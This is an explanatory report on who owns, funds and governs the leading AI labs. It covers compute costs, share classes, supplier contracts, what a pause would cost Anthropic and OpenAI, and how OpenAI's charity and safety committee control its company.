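# Who owns and governs the largest AI labs, and how that shapes their safety commitments

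## What makes these labs different from other companies, and what have they promised?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known in the West are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the leading Chinese labs. In most respects these are ordinary technology businesses, but they must spend enormous sums long before they know what a model will earn, and some of them say their own product could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing in November 2026 includes warnings about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Lichtenberg noted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Most of the labs have made public promises about safety. Such promises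 can be expensive to keep, so it matters who owns a lab, who can overrule its chief executive and who funds it.

### Why a frontier model costs so much

A large language model is a neural network: in effect, a very long list of numbers (its parameters) that turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. Training begins with random numbers. A computer runs a fragment of text through the network, compares the prediction with the fragment that really followed, and adjusts every parameter slightly to shrink the error. Then it does the same again, trillions of times. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six arithmetic operations per parameter per fragment:

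operations ≈ 6 × parameters × fragments of text

Training a hypothetical but realistic model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion fragments of text would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. One AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 9,500 years to do this, while 100,000 of them wired together would need five weeks.

People in the field use "compute" to mean chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity they draw, as well as the cost of all three. Returns on compute diminish steeply. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error fell roughly as the inverse 0.05 power of the compute spent on it, so cutting the error by a tenth took about eight times the compute if the method stayed the same. Better methods have since reduced the compute needed for a given result, but labs have mostly used the gain to pursue more capable models.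 They also need chips for failed experiments, for further training by trial and error, and to answer paying users. In a talk published by Stanford University's entrepreneurship programme, STVP (2024), the speaker told students that the great majority of the money AI start-ups raise goes to cloud providers, the firms that rent out computing.

OpenAI's early history shows how this changed the kind of organisation that could do the work. It began in December 2015 as a charity. The founding announcement, which the Future of Life Institute (2015) also carried, listed donors who had committed a total of $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. The charity received much less than $1 billion. OpenAI (2024) later put the total at under $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. OpenAI published those figures while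 it was fighting a lawsuit from Musk, so its account of who wanted what deserves some caution. But the two sides agreed on roughly how much money the project needed. In early 2017 the team estimated that the compute for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work) might cost billions of dollars a year. Musk wrote in December 2018 that the project needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

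In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a company, beneath the charity, that could take investors' money. The company employed most of the staff, then about 100 people. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the charity.

Anthropic now pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute under one contract, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Three or four days of that contract cost about as much as all the donations OpenAI's charity had collected. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (2026) that Anthropic's future leases for compute and infrastructure come to $417 billion. A compute commitment is a contract that binds a lab to pay for capacity in later years, whether or not it turns out to need it. Donations can still support a research group that studies models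 others have trained, but they can't cover the cost of training a frontier model.

A rich backer can delay a lab's need for outside investors. Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, but the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL have since bought stakes, according to Griessel's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (2026).

### Boards, shares, charities and public benefit corporations

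A company's **board of directors** chooses the chief executive and can dismiss that person. Shareholders usually elect the directors, can remove them, and are the only people who can sue them for neglecting their duties, as Anthropic noted in 2023 when it explained how its own structure differs. Anthropic's shareholders elect three of its seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, appoints the other four.

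**Share classes** can separate voting power from ownership of a company's value. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and its founder holds ten that carry ten votes each, while the other 90 carry one vote each. The founder then has 100 of the 190 votes, a majority, but owns only a tenth of the company's value. Meta has this kind of structure. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, owns about 13% of the value and casts about 61% of the votes, according to Gioino's *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes* (2026). In October 2026 Meta announced another class of shares, with no votes. Zuckerberg can use these shares to raise cash, buy companies or pay AI researchers without weakening his control, according to Hoffman's *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* (2026).

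**A controlled company**, such as SpaceX, is a listed company in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. Stock exchanges normally require most of a listed company's directors to be independent of the company, but they exempt controlled companies. Reuters' *SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk can retain board control* reports that SpaceX's only remaining obligation of this kind is to have an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors. Meta has the same exemption but has continued to choose mostly independent directors, so controlled status alone doesn't reliably indicate how independent a board is.

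**A charity can own a company**, or control one without owning most of it. The OpenAI Foundation, successor to the charity founded in 2015, has no owners. It held 26% of the business, OpenAI Group, when the two reorganised in October 2025. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. But the Foundation has rights that no other shareholder has: it appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

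**A public benefit corporation (PBC)** is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic is a Delaware PBC whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Its charter plainly allows directors to hold back a profitable model because they think it is dangerous. OpenAI Group is also a PBC.

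### Four kinds of safety commitment

A safety commitment is a lab's public statement of what it will or won't do to limit harm from its models. These commitments differ in who wrote them and who can change them.

AI companies have made some promises jointly, usually at a government's invitation. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed with the White House to have their models tested internally and externally before release, protect the trained parameters from theft, share information about risks, and develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies went further, promising to publish policies defining what level of severe risk they would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. The sixteen included xAI and the Chinese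 lab Zhipu, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. Both pledges were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them, and the signatories have kept them unevenly.

The Seoul signatories promised to write safety frameworks, which are policies that link dangerous abilities in a model to tests, safeguards and decisions about release. The frameworks centre on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the lab's own rules require stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. Some frameworks have contained unilateral commitments, which are promises to take an action, such as pausing training, whatever competitors do. A lab may also publish a risk report, which gives its argument and evidence about how much danger its current models pose. It may let an outside evaluator, an organisation independent of the lab, test the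 models or check the argument. All of this is at the lab's discretion, because it can change its own framework.

A company cannot so easily rewrite legal conditions set by an authority. When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, so it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general. Under that memorandum, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can order changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own thresholds, as Stokel-Walker reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

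In spending and staffing pledges, labs promise resources rather than conduct. McKay reported in *OpenAI Completes Restructuring* that the OpenAI Foundation has earmarked $25 billion for medical research and what it calls "AI resilience". In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the compute it had then secured, spread over four years, to research on keeping very capable AI under human control. Pledges like these are often hard to check, even though they contain a number, because the lab usually decides what counts towards it and seldom publishes the accounts.

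### The main labs in December 2026

| Lab | Legal form | Who elects the directors | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a charity's control | OpenAI Foundation appoints all | Investors; customers |
| Anthropic | PBC, listed since November 2026 | LTBT appoints four of seven; shareholders elect three, with 50.1% of that vote in the founders' hands | Investors, including Amazon and Google; customers |
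| Google DeepMind | Unit of Alphabet, a listed company | Alphabet's shareholders; its two founders had about half the votes in early 2025 | Alphabet's profits, mostly from Google advertising |
| Meta | Listed controlled company | Zuckerberg, with about 61% of votes | Advertising |
| xAI | Unit of SpaceX, a listed controlled company | Musk, with over 82% of votes at the June 2026 listing | SpaceX's revenue and share sales |
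| DeepSeek | Private company in Hangzhou | Shareholders, under Liang's control | Liang's hedge fund at first; outside investors since 2026 |
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | Unit of a listed company | Shareholders, with a partnership of senior managers nominating most candidates | Online retail and cloud computing |

Two of these entries may change. Musk's 82% figure comes from AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026). In October, the boards of SpaceX and of Tesla, Musk's car company, set up committees to explore a merger. According to Dow's *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* (2026), the merger would dilute every shareholder except Musk.

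DeepSeek's ownership is also changing fast. Company records that Liu examined in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (2026) list 31 investors in its second outside funding round. Press reports put the round at about 105.5 billion yuan, with 27% from state capital, but DeepSeek has not confirmed the amounts. The investors put their money into a partnership instead of buying DeepSeek's shares directly, and a firm 99% owned by Liang runs that partnership. This helps Liang keep control while raising outside money, much as Meta's ten-vote shares do for its founder. Liu also reports rumors of a stock-market listing in 2027.

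### How structure could affect safety

A lab's ownership and governance could affect a decision about a dangerous model in three ways: by shaping who decides, what those people may legally consider, and how much financial pressure they are under.

The table shows who elects directors, which only partly indicates who approves a release. Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone acting in his place decides. The SSC can intervene afterwards. Anthropic's process is less clear. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule in the prospectus that refers such decisions to the board. If there is none, the trust influences releases through its choice of directors and their choice of chief executive. That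 influence is slow, though a chief executive who expects to be held accountable for a bad release may well act differently beforehand.

Anthropic argued in 2023 that every accountability mechanism in ordinary company law pushes directors towards shareholders' financial interests. It conceded that becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC) solves only part of the problem, because it lets directors consider the public but does not give the public any power over them. Even in an ordinary company, directors can defend a good deal of caution as sound business, since a disaster would ruin the shareholders too. Nor can other shareholders vote out leaders such as Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk for being careful. So the PBC form should matter most where caution would lose money even in the long run, or where most of the harm would fall on outsiders.

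Of the three pressures, money is the easiest to quantify. If Anthropic held back a model for three months, it would owe $3.75 billion for that period under the SpaceX contract alone, regardless of how the delay affected its income. Alphabet and Meta can cover a delay with advertising revenue, which should make waiting easier to afford, though they won't necessarily wait. Pressure can also come from inside. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of OpenAI's business, and Ellen Aprill, a charity law scholar at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

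These routes can work against each other, as they did at OpenAI in November 2023. The charity's board had undisputed authority to dismiss Altman, and the company's founding papers put its mission ahead of investors' returns. The board dismissed him on 17 November, but employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, had prompted the dismissal, so the episode is weak evidence about how a board would fare in a dispute over a dangerous model. It is much better evidence that staff and investors can reverse a decision that formally belonged to the board alone.

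## How does the cost of computing decide who has influence over a lab?

Microsoft had no seat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but it was OpenAI's largest investor, supplied its compute, and held a licence to its models. Within three days, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. If the board had refused to reinstate him, it might have been left in charge of a company with hardly any staff, while Microsoft continued the work with OpenAI's former employees and technology.

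The companies that pay for frontier AI have since put in far more money but have bought very few votes. They mostly hold nonvoting shares, licences and contracts. Contracts probably matter most, because they set what a lab must pay and what it must achieve before it gets more money.

### Cloud companies that invest in their customers

Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for shares in a lab, and the lab spends the money renting the cloud company's servers. The cloud company gets its cash back as revenue and still owns the shares, though it must build and power the servers. The lab gets compute it could not otherwise have afforded. Both companies then find it harder to end the arrangement.

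Microsoft and OpenAI have worked in roughly this way since 2019. By its October 2025 reorganisation, OpenAI had agreed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (24matins, 2026) gives the same figure. Microsoft's stake of about 27% gives it no board seats.

Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their partnership in April 2026. Under OpenAI's published terms, Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap, but Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

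Under the terms OpenAI announced in October 2025, the revenue share was to last until a panel of experts verified that OpenAI had built AGI, so a technical judgement about a model's abilities would have ended a large stream of payments. The April terms make the payments independent of technical progress. This bears on safety because it removes one financial reason to argue over how capable a model is.

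Microsoft depends on OpenAI too, and would hurt its own business if it stopped supplying OpenAI with computing. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than Microsoft made from Xbox.

Anthropic depends on several compute suppliers rather than one. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports, citing the final prospectus, that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's shares after the November 2026 listing and Google owned 13.4%. Those shares carry no vote on general matters. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also supply Anthropic's compute, sell its models to their own customers and build competing models (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*).

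In return, Anthropic has promised each of them a minimum amount of business. The minimum was $121.3 billion for Google and $110.0 billion for Amazon in an amended filing (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Microsoft's minimum had reached $47.2 billion by the final prospectus (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Adding it Up*). Anthropic owes these sums "regardless of actual usage", in the words of the October filing examined in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). It can end the agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches one and does not fix the breach.

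Google and Amazon have also promised further investment, on conditions:

- **Google** will provide up to $10 billion more if Anthropic asks for it by the end of 2030. Google can defer money tied to targets for Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. Anthropic says it has exceeded the targets in the past, but the public version of the contract blacks them out.
- **Amazon** will provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic meets milestones for compute capacity.

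A long pause could delay Google's money by reducing revenue, and Amazon's by slowing the expansion of capacity. The contracts limit Amazon's stake in Anthropic to 12% and Google's to 14.99%, unless the investor waives its own limit. Amazon has not waived its limit, so the 12% and the 14.6% in the prospectus must be based on different ways of counting shares. Without the limit, Amazon would hold 23.6%, because it can still convert old loans into shares.

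SpaceX differs from other suppliers because it owns xAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's computing capacity. The monthly bill rises to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026. But Zinner found that after early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could cancel to cut its costs during a pause, and Elon Musk could cancel to take a large block of compute away from a rival.

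### Chip makers that buy shares in their customers

On the day its public offering closed, Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of nonvoting shares to seven companies in its supply chain. Anthropic (2026) named the buyers, and Cape Fear Advisors took the amounts from the final prospectus.

| Buyer | Paid | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0bn | Cloud capacity and its own AI chips |
| Nvidia | $10.0bn | AI chips |
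| AMD | $2.5bn | AI chips |
| Broadcom | $1.0bn | Leased computing equipment |
| Microsoft | $1.0bn | Cloud capacity |
| Micron | $1.0bn | Memory chips, for the industry generally |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5bn | Chip manufacturing, for the industry generally |

The new shares came to about 2.4% of the company, and Nvidia can't vote them. They carry the same claim on profits as ordinary shares, and they generally turn into voting shares if the holder sells them to an unconnected buyer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

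Suppliers had already promised much of this $26 billion. Google's $10 billion counted against financing it had already promised, and AMD's $2.5 billion counted against a commitment of up to $5 billion that depended on the delivery and deployment of its chips. Nvidia had agreed in 2025 to invest up to $10 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors infers that this purchase fulfils that agreement. If so, at most $3.5 billion of the total was new. But the sale turned conditional promises into cash, so Anthropic no longer has to meet the conditions attached to that part.

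Broadcom has the most elaborate terms. It leases equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of loan, in place of cash rent, which helps Anthropic through a bad quarter. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the notes carry interest of 9% a year if issued in normal conditions and 13% if issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter, so a long delay becomes steadily more expensive. If Anthropic deferred $1 billion of rent for three years, it would owe about $1.31 billion at the normal rate and $1.47 billion at the higher one.

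Sometimes the lab can acquire shares in its supplier instead. Akamai, which runs data centres and computer networks, gave Anthropic the right to buy about 7.7 million of its shares at a fixed price. Anthropic earns that right in stages as it makes its first payment and commits to buying more compute, and Akamai can take shares back if Anthropic doesn't pay, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *What the Next Billion Costs* (2026). AMD made a similar deal with OpenAI in October 2025. The supplier gets no claim on the lab in these deals, but the lab has a reason to keep ordering.

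### Labs with a rich parent

A parent company such as Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX pays for its lab's compute, so it can influence the lab by setting and changing the budget. It doesn't need milestones or interest rates to do this.

A parent can also send its compute elsewhere. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic that xAI might have used. Google supplies chips to Anthropic as well as to its own lab, and it has guaranteed up to $44 billion of rent on data centres it does not own, compared with $6.5 billion the previous September. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) describes these guarantees as a way of selling Google's chips. They cost Google little unless a tenant stops paying. If Alphabet's own lab paused, outside customers could use part of the capacity, which would give Alphabet some cushion, but it would also be exposed to a downturn in the AI business as a whole.

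### Selling shares to the public

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised $91.6 billion in the public offering and $26.0 billion in a private sale to suppliers, leaving about $117 billion after fees and expenses. Public buyers got one vote per share, but not enough votes to replace any director.

Public shareholders can sell their shares, though. A falling share price makes employees' pay in shares worth less and new money more expensive to raise, although it doesn't take cash out of the company. At half the listing price, Anthropic would have to issue twice as many shares to raise another $117 billion. Public shareholders can also sue over misleading statements, so a listed lab has reason to be careful about what it promises on safety as well as on profits.

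Unlike Google's conditional financing, the $117 billion came with no revenue target. Anthropic can spend it on training, on safety research or on waiting.

### What six months of waiting would cost Anthropic

Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments came to $900.9 billion in November 2026, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). With no revenue at all, the proceeds of the share sale would last:

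$70.7 billion ÷ 12 ≈ $5.9 billion a month

$117 billion ÷ $5.9 billion ≈ 20 months

Anthropic's bills get bigger after the first year. The company expects $451.6 billion of the total to arise before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the first year. The remaining $381 billion or so is spread over 39 months, an average of $9.8 billion a month. On these figures, the money would run out after about 17 months, or somewhat later if monthly costs rise gradually.

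When Anthropic's commitments totaled $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion of that was subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Anthropic could presumably get out of part of the $213.8 billion in an emergency.

The calculation also leaves out wages and other running costs, which would shorten the period, and the cash Anthropic already had, which would lengthen it considerably. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put that earlier cash at $131 billion. With the share sale, that makes $248 billion, enough to cover the compute commitments for about two and a half years, even with the higher bills.

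"No revenue" is in any case an extreme assumption. A lab that stopped training new models could go on selling the old ones. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month, which is close to the monthly commitments. A six-month pause might then look like this, before wages and other costs:

| Revenue during the pause | Income | Compute commitments | Shortfall |
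|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the third-quarter level | $33.6bn | $35.4bn | $1.8bn |
| Halves at once | $16.8bn | $35.4bn | $18.6bn |
| Stops entirely | $0 | $35.4bn | $35.4bn |

Even the worst case would use less than a third of the money from the share sale, so Anthropic could afford a six-month pause. Whether it chose to pause would depend partly on what its rivals did in the meantime.

The harder problem would come after a pause, because Anthropic has multi-year contracts with its suppliers but not with most of its customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. If the pause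 sent customers to a competitor and they stayed, Anthropic would face the much larger bills of 2028 and 2029 with a smaller business than it had planned for.

How much a pause would hurt Anthropic depends on how cautiously it planned its compute purchases. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company bases them on a low-growth scenario, around the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible. If it has kept to that, it has some room for a pause that slows its growth. But its compute commitments have grown enormously since then, and outsiders can't check the forecast.

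A pause in training would also leave many chips without their usual workload. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $9.7 billion for computing for research and future models. Anthropic could move some of that capacity to safety research or paying customers, so not all of the money would be wasted.

### OpenAI has less room

OpenAI is still a private company and doesn't have to publish full accounts, so its figures come mostly from press reports. Based on those figures, its finances look much tighter.

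| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Compute commitments up to the end of 2030 | $451.6bn, including some other purchases | About $750bn |
| Recent share sale | $117bn after fees | $11bn |
| Recent quarterly operating loss | $567m | $13.5bn |
| Largest supplier-shareholders | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4% | Microsoft, about 27% in October 2025 |

Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) gives the commitments figure for OpenAI, Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) reports the share sale, and Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) reports the two losses. OpenAI's plans change quickly. In February 2026 it told investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on compute, and in a July presentation it raised that to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for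 compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Both figures were projections, and not all of the spending was under contract.

The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure averages $3.75 billion a month. It isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's $5.9 billion, because OpenAI's figure is spending minus revenue, while Anthropic's is a bill with no revenue subtracted.

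At its 2026 rate, OpenAI would use up $22.5 billion during a six-month pause, even if it lost no customers. That is more than the $20 billion it was trying to raise in December 2026, after cutting its target. It has also put off its stock-market listing until 2027, according to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Is Burning $45 Billion This Year, 80% More Than It Planned*. OpenAI may have enough reserves to get through a pause, and its $1.25 trillion valuation suggests that investors still have confidence in it. But because it has to keep raising money, investors have regular opportunities to ask for things. OpenAI's funders therefore probably have more practical leverage than Anthropic's, even though a charity controls OpenAI's board.

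### Do investors push labs to cut safety?

Investors have pressed labs to change how they are governed. In April 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank said that its planned $40 billion investment in OpenAI could shrink to $20 billion unless OpenAI reorganised by the end of the year. OpenAI had by then proposed a structure in which its charity would no longer control the business. Investors got part of what they wanted. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the board's announcement of the reorganisation, said that the limit on investors' returns would go but the charity would keep control. SoftBank had asked for a different legal structure, which is quite different from asking for less testing or an earlier release.

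The pressure on OpenAI's board in November 2023 is also well documented, but it concerned who should run the company.

The best evidence about Anthropic is the company's own account of its finances. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly", the company wrote in its October filing, to generate the cash for its commitments. This shows that Anthropic needs to grow, but not that anyone has weakened a safeguard to do so. Large fixed bills could plausibly lead a lab to release models sooner, or test them less, than it otherwise would, but a lab that sells mainly to businesses also has commercial reasons to avoid releasing something dangerous or unreliable.

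Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks that in the same filing Anthropic is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" to sound like a normal company. If he is right, the prospect of public shareholders has already changed what Anthropic says, though perhaps not what it does. The filing is a sales document as well as a legal one, so it is a poor guide to how the company would behave in a crisis.

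The suppliers' contracts let Google defer money and SpaceX leave, and they make Broadcom's notes cost more during a breach. As Zinner points out, having such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The suppliers also have reasons to want both safety and growth. At the listing price, Amazon's convertible loans alone were a claim on about $152.8 billion of Anthropic's shares. Amazon would lose heavily if Anthropic caused a disaster, and it would also lose if Anthropic stopped growing.

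The lack of recorded demands is weak evidence that the money has had no effect, because a funder may never need to make one. Anthropic's executives chose to sign these contracts, and Amodei said the reason was that a lab with too little compute loses customers to its competitors. The executives know what a month's delay costs without Amazon telling them. If they brought a release forward for that reason, there would be no record of an investor asking them to.

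## How does a charity control OpenAI, and what can its safety committee stop?

OpenAI's investors and suppliers can press it to grow, but the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, chooses its directors, and a committee of the Foundation's board can stop the company from releasing a model. No other frontier lab works this way. The arrangement dates from October 2025 and is a compromise between investors, who wanted ordinary shares with no limit on their profits, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who wanted the charity to keep control.

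### The original design

OpenAI's founders registered it in Delaware in December 2015 as a corporation without stock, according to the certificate reproduced in OpenAI (2017). It had no shareholders, nobody outside the board could vote the directors out, and the directors picked their own successors.

When the charity set up a company in 2019 to raise money, it kept the right to manage that company directly. Investors got a capped share of future profits and no say in running the business. The company warned them that its duty to its mission came before profit and that they would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

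The caps would have mattered only if OpenAI had become one of the most profitable companies in history. Its founders thought this was possible because a company that built AGI might earn far more than it needed to reward investors for their risk.

### The board dismisses Altman

In November 2023, four of the board's six members (Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and remove his ally Greg Brockman as chair. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave almost no further explanation.

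Some investors considered suing the board, according to a Reuters report cited in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), but the staff had more power. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, although he had voted to dismiss Altman. Employees also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

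When the board agreed to reinstate Altman, D'Angelo stayed on, but Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair.

A board can vote to remove a chief executive, but it can't make people work for the replacement. This is a particular weakness in an AI lab, where much of the value lies in the staff's skills. OpenAI's board weakened its position further by explaining so little. It might have kept more of the staff on its side with clear evidence of a dangerous model, but nobody has tested that.

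The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate Altman's removal. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, it found that the removal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not a safety dispute, and that Altman's conduct had not required it.

OpenAI never published the full report, and trust is hard to separate completely from safety. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the directors doubted whether they could oversee the company at all, rather than objecting to a particular model. A safety committee has the same problem if it can't rely on what the company tells it.

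### Two attorneys general block the first plan

In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors. The money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company with uncapped shares, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. That December OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run the whole business. The charity would have held a minority stake, with no more say over AI than any other minority shareholder, and spent its money on causes such as health care, education and science.

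Unlike an ordinary start-up, OpenAI couldn't change who controlled it with only its investors' consent, because the charity in control has to use its assets and powers for its stated purpose. In Delaware the attorney general represents the people a charity exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024, hired the investment bank Moelis to examine the finances, and worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the charity's control.

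After several more months of negotiation, both attorneys general agreed not to object to a revised plan if OpenAI met certain conditions. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and former OpenAI staff who had opposed the original plan, counts 20 conditions. The California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI signed a memorandum containing California's conditions, and Delaware's are nearly the same.

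| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| Control | The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. The company needs its written approval for certain major changes. The Foundation gives the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or of mission. |
| Mission | The company and the Foundation share one mission. The company publishes the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from 2018. The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the mission and the public, and the Foundation follows its charitable purpose. |
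| Safety | Directors consider only the mission on safety and security. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) stays with the Foundation and can halt releases. Its chair stays off the company's board but can attend its meetings. The company continues to reduce risks to teenagers and others. |
| Directors | A second director serves only on the Foundation's board within a year. Most of the company's directors are independent, as are all members of three key committees. Directors on both boards take yearly training in their duties. |
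| Support and reporting | The company gives the Foundation staff and technology free of charge. It publishes a yearly report on its mission. Both meet the attorney general's office regularly, and both keep their headquarters in California. |

Some of these commitments are much firmer than others. In the Charter, OpenAI makes an unusual promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, and to help it instead. But OpenAI agreed only to publish the Charter and use it as a guide. The promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain argues that it would need to be there to bind the company legally.

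### What the Foundation owns and what it controls

The Foundation has two kinds of shares in OpenAI Group, the company. Its ordinary shares, the 26% stake, were worth about $130 billion at the restructuring. Its Class N shares, which aren't tied to the company's value, give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors.

The Foundation can also remove directors by a simple decision of its own board. Other shareholders have a weaker version of this power. A two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove a director, but they can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation's ordinary shares count in that vote. If each ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, the other shareholders, with 74% of the shares, would need:

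66.7% ÷ 74% ≈ 90% of their own votes

The Foundation would then choose the replacements, so investors could harass a board they disliked but would find it very hard to take over. A smaller Foundation stake would make this somewhat easier. At 20%, the other shareholders would need about 83% of their own votes.

The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N shares, weaken their rights, rewrite its mission or sell the business. It needs the same approval to create new shares that vote on directors, apart from some that it issues in acquisitions. But the Foundation's board can give up the Class N shares. The attorneys general would get notice and could go to court, but the conditions don't give them a veto.

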